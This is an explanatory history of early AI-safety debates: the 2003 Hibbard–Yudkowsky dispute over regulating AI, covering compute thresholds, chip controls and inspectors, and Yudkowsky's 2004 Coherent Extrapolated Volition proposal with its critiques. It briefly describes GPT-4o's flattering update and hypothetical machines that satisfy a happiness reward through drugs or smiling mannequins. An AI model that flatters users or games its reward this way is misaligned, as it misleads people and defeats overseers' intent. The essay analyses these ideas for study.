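The GPT-4o update did not test Hibbard's design, though, because OpenAI used ratings of single answers, together with other rewards, whereas Hibbard wanted a machine that predicted people's happiness over the long term. He had warned in 2004 against immediate pleasure at the cost of later unhappiness, and the flattering update is a mild example. The update is also little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's objection about galaxies of smiling faces, which concerns a machine whose flaw becomes apparent only once nobody can correct it. OpenAI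 could correct its mistake within days because GPT-4o could not stop the company from replacing it.

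## The 2003 dispute over government regulation

Hibbard thought companies and governments would reward their machines for human happiness only if the law required it. He made this argument in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines that he posted to the AGI and SL4 mailing lists on 9 May 2003 (Hibbard 2003). Yudkowsky (2003) answered every point less than six hours later, and the argument continued under the same subject line until the end of the month.

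### A question in Congress

Hibbard warned in his critique that people working towards the Singularity might resist regulation as interference with their research, and he cited an earlier SL4 discussion of testimony before "Congressman Brad Sherman's committee". He was probably referring to a House Science Committee hearing of 9 April 2003 on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Sherman, a California Democrat, sat on the committee, which Sherwood Boehlert chaired. According to the House Science Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the bill would authorise up to $350 million for research at the National Science Foundation.

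According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Sherman spent his five minutes on machine and engineered intelligence. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and pointed out that the need to stop nuclear weapons spreading arose less than a decade after Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about nuclear explosions. He then asked each witness how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Ray Kurzweil said 26. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45, and Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, said 25 to 30. The political scientist Langdon Winner said, "Actually, I hope never". He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that research was heading towards a successor to the human species, and he asked why public money should pay for it.

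None of the four proposed a law on AI in answer to Sherman. The members argued about who should study the consequences of nanotechnology. Kurzweil, who favoured open debate, shared one congressman's worry about undue regulation. Sherman and his colleague Chris Bell later asked the committee to reserve 5% of the research money for societal and ethical questions. The committee voted this down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). SpaceNews listed a more modest amendment by Sherman, specifying that research on societal concerns should include the implications of non-human intelligence.

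Hibbard could take some encouragement from the fact that Sherman, an elected politician, had raised the subject of superhuman intelligence on his own initiative, even though the witnesses thought it was decades away. But Sherman got only a few minutes to discuss it, and his colleagues would not set money aside.

### Greed and error

Hibbard's first and longest criticism was that the institute had ignored politics. He expected individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, to have the breakthrough ideas, but thought wealthy organisations would end up with them. These organisations could read published work, hire the researchers or buy the results. A government could also seize the research and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He thought the organisations that owned the largest computers would then choose their AIs' values, which would be profit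 for companies and political and military power for governments.

He thought the most dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He believed only a strong public movement could get a government to make their owners protect everyone's interests. The government would need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments already restrained companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting the environment.

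Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but because they might let people build an AI without understanding it, as he had said in 2001. He argued that if such people tried to give the AI a selfish goal, they would not take over the world, because it "would not hear what they thought they had said". He therefore thought that people fighting over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

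He also thought that people who did understand would have nothing to fight over. Women could not vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and he expected later generations to find his own time barbaric too. He therefore believed that no civilisation should fix its morality in place for the next billion years, and that an AI had to be capable of moral improvement and represent the whole species. In his view, anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to give it fair ones.

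The weak step here is inferring a person's character from their knowledge. Someone able to give an AI fair values may not want to, and their employer may not allow it. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but he offered no evidence. He added that he was not for sale at any price and that his own choices were all he controlled, which addresses Hibbard's worry only as it applies to Yudkowsky himself.

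On 26 May Hibbard wrote that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives. A company that skips a year of testing to beat a rival may destroy the world by accident, as Yudkowsky feared, and a law requiring the testing might prevent it. This seems a better argument for regulation than Hibbard's original one, because it holds even if no company could build an AI that served only its owners.

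Yudkowsky also objected that nobody could enforce Friendliness on an unwilling developer. He said he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation. He was probably right that a law cannot make a hostile or indifferent team build a Friendly AI. But a law might still stop that team from building any powerful AI, just as regulators often block other dangerous products.

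### What the guidelines left undefined

Hibbard's other three criticisms concerned the design, though he gave two of them a political point. The first was that rich organisations could exploit undefined words such as "valid" and "mistaken". Yudkowsky agreed that the definitions were missing and called this alarming. He wrote that a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, sensory information available to the AI, and computations it knows how to perform. But he did not expect precise definitions to restrain anyone, since he had never meant the guidelines to make programmers act against their will. He worried instead about people who used a wrong definition in good faith.

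Hibbard next criticized the definition of Friendliness itself. In the passage he cited (section 3.4.4 of the web edition of *Creating Friendly AI*, 5.6.3 of the PDF), the AI sorts the contents of human minds into three layers. Roughly, these are what all humans share, the traits in which they differ by degree, and what is peculiar to each person. The AI then works out "normative altruism" from the first two. Hibbard objected that only an already superintelligent AI could know most of humanity well enough to do this. Until then, it would learn under values chosen by its programmers, and so by whoever employed them.

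Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not be acting in the real world. If it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because he would trust a programmer more than an infant AI. He accepted that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. In his rejoinder of 11 May, Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited access to the world, but pointed out that this one would need access to large numbers of people to learn what Friendliness was. Yudkowsky's approach makes an immature AI less likely to do harm on its own initiative, but it does not resolve Hibbard's complaint, because the programmer is in charge during the period when an outsider could most easily correct the AI.

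Hibbard's last criticism was that intelligence needs senses and reinforcement learning as well as Bayesian reasoning. Yudkowsky took him to be proposing a non-Bayesian kind of reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. He also claimed that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard denied proposing this and said his point was that the institute had put parts of a theory of intelligence into its theory of safety. For example, its guidelines required an AI to model how it came to exist, which Hibbard said any sufficiently intelligent machine would do anyway.

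Hibbard thought it was enough to make an AI's learning and reasoning accurate, give it the right values, and choose well-adjusted people to teach it. He wanted the public to monitor those teachers and the authorities to screen them the way they screen people who control major weapons. If the institute was right, a regulator would also have to judge how the AI reasoned about its own goals, which is much harder.

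Durant Schoon defended the institute's approach on 14 May. He argued that an AI that understood why its values were good could rebuild them if its surroundings changed or somebody tampered with them (Schoon, 2003). He also thought people should prepare for an AI that improved too fast for them to control, in which case no regulatory guidelines could help. Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values, so an AI that reviews its values needs something to judge them by, which the institute had left undefined.

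Hibbard was right about the dependence on starting values, which applies to any AI that revises its own goals. But those values need not be simple enough to write into a law. For example, an AI could start by valuing whatever its teachers would approve of after long thought, though an inspector would have great trouble checking this.

### Six assumptions about AI

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics came from a different view of AI from his own. He listed six assumptions that he believed lay behind that view and rejected all of them. Hibbard responded to each one the next day.

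| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence involves understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on computing resources and on efficient algorithms. Powerful organisations will get hold of the essential algorithms. |
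| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI. Everyone's AIs improve gradually at about the same rate. | He asked where this had come from, since his book discusses how to train young AIs and how AIs will evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is easy to specify reliably. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | The public expects this of nuclear regulators. It won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
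| Officials can understand the design choices that matter to society, and public control of them is worth more than the greater competence of the developers. | Organisations will have motives to make harmful choices. An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

The comparison with nuclear power only partly supported Hibbard's case. He said Americans had decided democratically to stop building nuclear plants, which shows that the public can halt a technology it distrusts. But Winner had told Congress a month earlier that the essential questions about nuclear power's cost, safety and waste took decades to surface. Inspectors can also measure radiation and test a cooling system, but nobody in 2003 had a test for an AI's values.

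Hibbard rejected the assumption about gradual progress more firmly than was consistent with his forecasts. He expected machine intelligence to grow very quickly in the end, but on 26 May he wrote that the first intelligent machines could be decades away and that years or even decades would then pass before the Singularity. Yudkowsky overstated Hibbard's view but was right that Hibbard was counting on a long warning.

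### Time to react

Goertzel had prompted that forecast with a message on 23 May, which Hibbard quoted in his reply. Goertzel thought the key division was between people who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely, after some radical insight into AI design, and people who expected to approach true AI gradually. He considered government regulation and careful peer review "potentially relevant" only if progress was gradual. He expected a semi-hard takeoff, "which doesn't really bring much reassurance".

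Hibbard gave two main reasons for expecting a slow approach. First, he wrote that a machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, and that no research at the time was making real progress on this problem. Second, he argued that good judgement takes experience. Humans need decades of it, and a superintelligent machine might learn faster but have more to learn.

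He considered three policies. He thought Joy's proposal to prohibit AI was technically impossible and politically unlikely. He also thought that leaving AI unregulated, which he said most members of SL4 wanted, was politically impossible because voters, already primed by science fiction, would become frightened once machines began to surprise them. He called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives, but he did not want it yet because he thought it would be counter-productive while nobody had anything close to real intelligence.

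The plan therefore depended on people noticing an intelligent machine and having time to pass a law. Hibbard accepted that regulation would be too late if the Singularity came too quickly. He thought a secret project would probably not stay secret for long in a wealthy, open country with many whistle-blowers. He added that an AI built on his principles or on the institute's would not hide from people, but this would not help a regulator find AIs built on other principles, which are the ones it would most want to find.

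How hard it is to specify good values is a separate question, and it matters about as much. If takeoff were slow and values were hard to specify, regulators could learn from accidents and hold back a reckless project, but they could not certify that an AI's goals were good. If takeoff were fast and values were easy to specify, the first team would decide how everyone else lived. The case for public control would be very strong, but the law would have to exist before anyone had seen an intelligent machine. Hibbard's plan works best with a slow takeoff and easily specified values. Yudkowsky's indifference to politics makes most sense if takeoff is fast and almost nobody can specify values at all.

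In the same message Hibbard answered several objections from the list. One was that government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs. He replied that they had included the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince the regulators. Others feared that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He thought outlaws would lose more by having to hide their computers and staff, and that the government could pay for its own safe AI project. He could imagine a budget on the scale of American defence spending, then $0.4 trillion a year, or larger.

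He called the possibility that some countries would not regulate AI "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would spread, cooperate and build it first. When people asked how humans could inspect AIs more intelligent than themselves, he answered that safe AIs could design later ones and check one another's work. This arrangement depends on the first AI being safe, which human inspectors would have to establish without help from other AIs.

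Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0, and much of his case rests on that estimate. As a hypothetical example, a clumsy law that gave humanity a 10% chance of safe AI would be a great improvement if the chance without it were 1%, but would make things much worse if that chance were 30%. Hibbard gave reasons to distrust the motives of powerful organisations, but he did not base his figure on a calculation.

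### The draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation". He asked for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard sent a draft three days later, warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine it.

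Hibbard's draft rule covered any artifact that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, which he meant to be low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a human. Most weather models would fall outside the rule because they did not learn, and other harmless applications could apply for exemptions. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses. The rule required human happiness to be the machine's only initial reinforcement value. As in his 2001 design, a separately trained recogniser would define happiness, and under the draft, experts in human behaviour would train it.

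He described a strict and a less strict way to enforce it. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit, perhaps with private companies taking part and several designs competing. Under the less strict version, the government would also license outside projects and embed inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they had complied. In both cases, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

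Hibbard proposed that outside reviewers examine AGI projects before they finished, with the power to stop them. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 against letting a board of prestigious scientists impose its own ideas about Friendliness. Hibbard's reviewers would have the narrower task of checking designs against an existing rule. But the draft said much more about reviewing designs than about testing finished machines. A learning machine with an approved design can still learn something its designers did not intend, and an inspector would have to study its behaviour to find out.

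Hibbard proposed to catch illegal projects through their hardware and their staff. Computer chips were everywhere, but few factories made them. He suggested controls on any chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. With N at 10¹⁵, that meant chips above 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations per second. Such chips could detect when they were part of a large cluster working on one problem, and stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could restrict their sale to inspected computing centres. Any cluster of fewer than M slower chips would stay under the limit:

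Fewer than 1,000 chips × 10¹² operations per second = less than 10¹⁵

The police could also recruit informers, because ambitious projects need many experts, who feud with one another and take bribes. Treaties would ban military use of machines above the limit, under an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The limit was the weakest part of the proposal. Hibbard thought machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in a large facility, but his example of one ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, a twenty-fifth of his limit, so the rule would not have covered an AI on that machine. He listed the general problem among his "wild cards". Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at 10¹¹ operations per second, for instance, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire AI designers. He replied that no plan could cover every contingency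 and that the government would have to adapt. A regulator could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but would then have to inspect many more machines.

### The objection to the draft

Yudkowsky attacked the happiness rule on the day Hibbard posted it, writing that a machine could satisfy it with "euphoride", a hypothetical bliss drug, or with his tiny mannequins. In a clarification the next morning, Hibbard wrote that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which long-term happiness goes with things like family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like loneliness and drug addiction. The machine would act on that model, he wrote, so it would not drug people.

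Hibbard compared this with his own marriage. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice was "a simple, grounded value" to him, but it had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The example helps Yudkowsky more than Hibbard, because if Hibbard valued only the sound, the tape would satisfy him. Hibbard would answer that simple values grow into richer ones as a mind learns, as a baby's love for its mother does. But then the law would specify only the machine's initial values, and the machine's safety would depend on how they developed.

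He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any value defined by what a machine can observe. He wrote that the institute avoided the problem by leaving its supergoal undefined, and that this gave a loophole to anyone who wanted to evade safety guidelines. He had identified a real dilemma for lawmakers. An inspector can check a precise rule, but a machine may satisfy it in a terrible way. Lawmakers might come closer to what people want with a vaguer rule, but a company's lawyers could argue about its meaning for years.

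Yudkowsky added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard retorted that this would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Yudkowsky had nearly met his own challenge by naming a fairly specific rule that he evidently thought would help. The exchange also illustrates why he distrusted laws about design. Hibbard wanted to require the same design that Yudkowsky would have banned, and Congress would have had to decide which of them was right.

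The happiness rule would have been a mistake by Hibbard's own later judgement, since he gave up the design in 2012. A law passed in 2003 might have kept it compulsory long after that. Yudkowsky's objection, as Hibbard quoted it, did not apply to the licences, embedded inspectors and chip controls. These did not depend on the happiness rule, and a regulator could have used them to enforce a different one.

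### Contempt for democracy

By then the argument had turned to whether voters should have any say. On 21 May Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She called Hibbard's faith in them touching. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy". He thought democracy gave people an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

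Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. He later collected the exchange on a web page, where he accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". He wrote that it reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and that movements that claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always cause misery when they gain power.

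The charge fits Atkins's message better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's complaint was about competence, and it has some merit, because a vote cannot settle whether a design works. He had also said on 10 May that a Friendly AI should represent the whole species rather than any individual or civilisation. He therefore wanted the public's interests to count but did not trust elected politicians to protect them. Hibbard had readily agreed that governments could be badly intentioned or incompetent, but he thought the alternatives were worse.

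Hibbard gave the job of judging AI designs to inspectors and the national academies, under laws made by elected governments. Atkins's examples therefore matter less than they would if Hibbard had given that job to the public. He wanted the public to insist on safety and to consent to what was happening, because people resist changes that others force on them. Yudkowsky's argument about competence hardly addresses consent, since a team could be right about its design and still lack permission from the billions of people whose lives it would change.

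Hibbard was still arguing for regulation three years later. In a message of 10 May 2006, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard 2006), he objected that a forthcoming conference had no speaker in favour of government regulation. The same day he sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard 2006). He asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone but a government would enforce its design. In 2001 the institute had hoped to persuade other developers to adopt Friendliness voluntarily, which would require neither a takeover nor government enforcement. This did not answer Hibbard's question about developers who were unwilling to listen.

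## Coherent Extrapolated Volition, 2004

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. In 2001, Yudkowsky had only a working assumption that Friendliness meant roughly respecting and fulfilling people's wishes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced this assumption with a procedure for finding out what people wish. The proposal also answered the question of who decides the first superintelligent AI's goals. The programmers would build the procedure, but its result would depend on the predicted wishes of everyone alive.

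"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" explained what Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to do, not how to build one. He thought that choosing a good goal was easier than building an AI that actually had the goal its programmers thought it had. He wrote that until somebody solved the harder problem, a designer's intentions would make no difference to the outcome.

### Volition and extrapolation

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A, decides to take it, and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was, which is box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

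This case is easy because a Fred who knows one more fact is almost the same person. Yudkowsky then imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, and asked what Fred would want a Friendly AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have rejected many of his people's beliefs. Extrapolation means predicting what this changed Fred would want. The AI would make the prediction using a model of Fred's mind and whatever else it knew.

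Besides knowing more, the extrapolated Fred would think faster. Somebody who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought. The extrapolated Fred would also be more like the person Fred wishes he were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Without it, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

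Finally, the extrapolation would assume that people had grown up further together. The AI would predict how they influence one another over time, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become a very different person.

The murder example goes further than the box example because it involves overruling one part of Fred in favor of another, rather than just correcting his choice with a fact. Yudkowsky settled the conflict by appealing to Fred's own wish to be a better person, which works only if that wish is reasonably clear.

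### Agreement and restraint

Yudkowsky described three ways extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it holds a diamond. He would accept at once that the diamond is in box B, so the distance is short. At medium distance, a person would need long education and argument before accepting the wish, and at long distance they could not understand it at all.

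Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, without much spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. The AI would weigh the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gave no formula, but if strength were a number, 60 people at strength 1 would contribute 60 points, and 10 people at strength 8 would contribute 80.

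The AI would act where people's wishes cohere, but would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought the AI should not push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The AI would leave people's options open where the future depends on decisions they have not yet made. A young AI that found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing.

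*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a simpler example. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

This bias towards prevention is less cautious than it sounds, because an AI could change people's lives drastically just by preventing things, for example by stopping everyone from eating meat or having children. Yudkowsky also weakened the rule. He saw CEV as an "initial dynamic", the procedure an AI starts with, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Two days after writing the rules about how much agreement the AI needs, he decided they might make this first procedure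 too hard to replace. He left them in the text as features of a world he would like to live in, and added that the essay was "already obsolete".

### Reasons for consulting everyone

Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003 that no civilisation should fix its morality in place, and he designed CEV with the worry that programmers might do this with their own. He complained that no other proposal he had seen for AI morality included a way out if its author had chosen the wrong principles. Under CEV, the AI would change course as soon as it predicted that people would later object. If people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes at all, it would replace itself with something else or shut down.

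He also thought that any list of principles would leave things out. If human psychology contains hundreds of drives and somebody copies only ten of them, the AI will disregard the others. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

Yudkowsky's political argument for CEV was that it would give people no motive to fight over control of the first AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who knew how to control an AI's goals but worried about their own mistakes, and who asked themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so they would advise him to distrust his present opinions and consult wiser versions of everyone in the world. By the same reasoning, they should do so themselves. Both sides could agree on this procedure even if the programmers expected wiser people to embrace Islam and the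 American expected them to reject it.

Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to settle the question by experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the electron's mass doesn't depend on what the scientists believe, whereas the result of an extrapolation depends partly on how its designers define it.

The argument also works only for people who think they might be wrong. Yudkowsky set aside anyone who just wants to rule the world, and admitted he did not know whether the remaining projects would still have something to fight over. A reader commenting on the Arbital page suggested that they would. CEV gives equal weight to every living person, but others might want to count animals, the dead or future generations, or to weight people by their present influence. The researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project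 needs would also lose most of their influence under equal weighting.

### The selfish majority

A procedure that consults everyone may also treat minorities badly. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, or they might exclude the other 20% from later decisions. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV.

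Christian Rovner, who had sent Yudkowsky questions, objected to this. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would impose their own beliefs on everyone else. He guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong.

Yudkowsky also rejected giving each person a separate wish, because separate wishes could never combine to change that arrangement, whereas people's collective volition could choose to switch to individual wishes. He also worried that an AI that followed only a six-month-old's own wishes might never let the child grow into an ordinary adult. In the Sysop Scenario of 2001, nobody could alter anyone else without permission, but by 2004 he was no longer sure that ruling out all such changes would be good for people.

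### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's main remaining safeguard was the Last Judge, a person "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness" who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. The judge would answer only 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

He was not sure this was a good idea. He thought even a very good future would contain something that horrified a judge from the present, just as an American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage. But he also thought nobody should irrevocably launch an AI without verifying that it worked. He left the question of whether verification required a judge to a future theory of Friendly AI, and warned that a judge would be difficult to set up safely.

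The programmers would appoint the judge, or could vote themselves. The judge might see parents grieving for infants whom the AI had taken off the path to adulthood, and read the philosophical justification for doing so. Yudkowsky did not explain how one person could examine the future of a whole civilisation. The preview would have to come from the AI or its builders, so a fault in the AI's predictions could also mislead the judge.

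A refusal would stop the AI but could not correct it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. The programmers could then try another definition of what humanity wants, and he suggested allowing them at least three tries. He measured their influence in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one option:

Three tries: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

Sixteen tries: log₂ 16 = 4 bits

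He thought anyone who needed more than three was incompetent.

The Last Judge does not count as outside oversight, because the project decides whether to have one, chooses the person and can try again after a refusal. A court or an international body could appoint the judge instead and hold the off switch. That would give outsiders real power over the launch, but it would also give governments a reason to fight over the appointment, the kind of conflict CEV was designed to avoid. The veto would also come very late, after the project had built an AI that could predict humanity's wishes.

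Arbital describes a stricter version, which would keep the programmers from learning anything about the result that might tempt them to override it. The judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would keep the secret, but it would also give the judge a strong reason to approve, because refusing would be fatal.

On the same page, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" suggests a second check. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and use the result to approve or reject everyone else's extrapolated wishes. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the main extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if those people had unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the AI down. This might protect the world from a selfish majority, but it gives the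 final veto to the project's own supporters.

### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard thought CEV improved on the institute's guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that it still ignored the politics of the period before AI exists, a complaint he had also made in 2003. He doubted that the institute would finish ahead of Google, IBM, Microsoft, the American Defense Department and the Japanese government. If it did, he again expected the American government to seize the project. He cited a precedent from cryptography, writing that the government had threatened George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, with prison after Davida filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977.

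Yudkowsky had deliberately discouraged speculation about what CEV would decide. He was so worried that people would waste their time on it that he began charging members of the SL4 list $10 to speculate for 48 hours, or $1,000 to speculate until the Singularity. Members could point out problems for free. This policy makes some sense for guesses about an unbuilt machine, but it does not answer Hibbard's question about rivals and governments.

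Hibbard's best point was that an AI that finds no coherent wishes shuts down harmlessly but does nothing to stop other projects. He thought such a failure likely, because even a very powerful AI can predict only a range of futures, and people may want different things in each. The document partly answers this. Yudkowsky thought CEV might need only enough agreement for "emergency first aid", and it is easier to imagine people agreeing on a few urgent dangers than on a whole way of life. The AI might, for example, be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposal.

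Hibbard also repeated his 2003 question about what values would guide an immature AI. This was a real but acknowledged gap, since Yudkowsky had left out the technical side of the design. Hibbard argued less convincingly that extrapolation is part of intelligence in general, because any intelligent machine predicts the results of its actions. A chess program predicts the results of its moves without working out whether its opponent would still want to win after years of reflection.

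He also found an inconsistency. Yudkowsky had mocked machines that learn from smiles, with the example of tiny smiling faces, yet relied on an AI that would notice if people screamed. CEV does depend on the AI correctly identifying people and their wishes, though recognising a scream is not the difficulty, as the two men had already argued over smiles.

Two further objections were weaker. Hibbard said CEV assumed a final state of human history, although Yudkowsky expected people to replace CEV. Hibbard also invoked Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the institute's hope of proving that an AI's goal would survive its self-modifications. The theorem states that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, but it does not show that the institute's proof is impossible.

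### Goertzel's alternative

Ben Goertzel objected to calling an extrapolated wish a person's volition. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) he rewrote the murder example so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The AI finds that Fred loves her because she reminds him, unconsciously, of his mother, and that this would disgust a more mature Fred. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the marriage is not part of Fred's volition. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that told him what he really wanted and then imposed it on him. He thought that discovering one's own mistakes is a large part of being human.

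The example shows how intrusive extrapolation could be, although CEV would not necessarily stop the wedding. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on wishes that many people share, and most people would probably want Fred to choose his own wife. He also hoped CEV would set a few general rules for the world and leave the details of people's lives alone.

Goertzel proposed that the AI search for a single set of goals and beliefs that was logically consistent, simple, supported by evidence and, on average, as similar as possible to the sets people actually hold. He thought programmers could soon build a small version for software agents with explicit goals.

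He had some experimental evidence for staying close to the starting point. When he used a reasoning program called PLN to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to the original. He acknowledged that this kind of repair was not quite the same as CEV, but the experiments show that a series of reasonable corrections can end far from where it began.

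Goertzel admitted that aggregation preserves more of humanity's bad side. Many Americans in 1800 supported slavery, and evidence alone might not have changed their minds.

It also requires a choice of average. Suppose three people score one policy 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. The ordinary average favours the first policy, by about 6.3 to 6, but the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, favours the second, by 6 to about 2.5. Goertzel regarded this freedom to choose as an advantage, because different groups could use the method to produce different goals that were all friendly to humans. He suspected that CEV would depend on similar choices if anyone defined it precisely. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he revised the idea in 2012 because people had confused aggregation with averaging, and proposed a creative blend of different values instead.

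### The order of learning

Extrapolation can give different results even for one person with the same information. Suppose Anna has no opinion on whether people should be free to erase painful memories. She will hear one argument for it and one against, each worth 4 points, but she gives only half weight to an argument that contradicts a view she already holds.

For, then against: 0 + 4 − 2 = +2

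Against, then for: 0 − 4 + 2 = −2

Anna ends up in favour in the first case and opposed in the second. Either way, she has heard both arguments, so she would learn nothing new from hearing them again, and her wish is settled.

One reply is that an ideal Anna would weigh both arguments equally and stay at zero. But the AI would have to decide that her sensitivity to their order was a fault, and remove it before she heard them. Some effects of order are not obviously faults. A person who spends ten years in a monastery and then ten in business may form different loyalties from one who does the reverse, and each may be glad of how they turned out.

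Yudkowsky would have had the AI try both orders and treat any difference between the results as spread, a reason to leave the question open. This works if the AI tries enough of the possible orders. But he also allowed it to try a different order of evaluation if the first produced no coherence, and to stop at the first coherent answer. If everybody were like Anna, each order of arguments would produce unanimous agreement, but on opposite answers, so an AI that only looked for coherence would accept whichever answer it found first.

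The same problem arises for groups. A commenter on the online essay *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggested finding humanity's common wishes first and extrapolating only those. This would avoid disagreements that develop during extrapolation, but it would miss agreements that people reach only after learning more. Yudkowsky was counting on those later agreements, because he thought many disagreements come from factual mistakes.

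### CEV after 2004

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he might scrap CEV the following year. He kept it as an ideal but later advised against trying it first. Arbital presents it as the best goal for an extremely advanced AI if its builders are very confident they can give it such a complicated goal. CEV might suit a project's second AI, after a first one with a limited task had removed the immediate danger.

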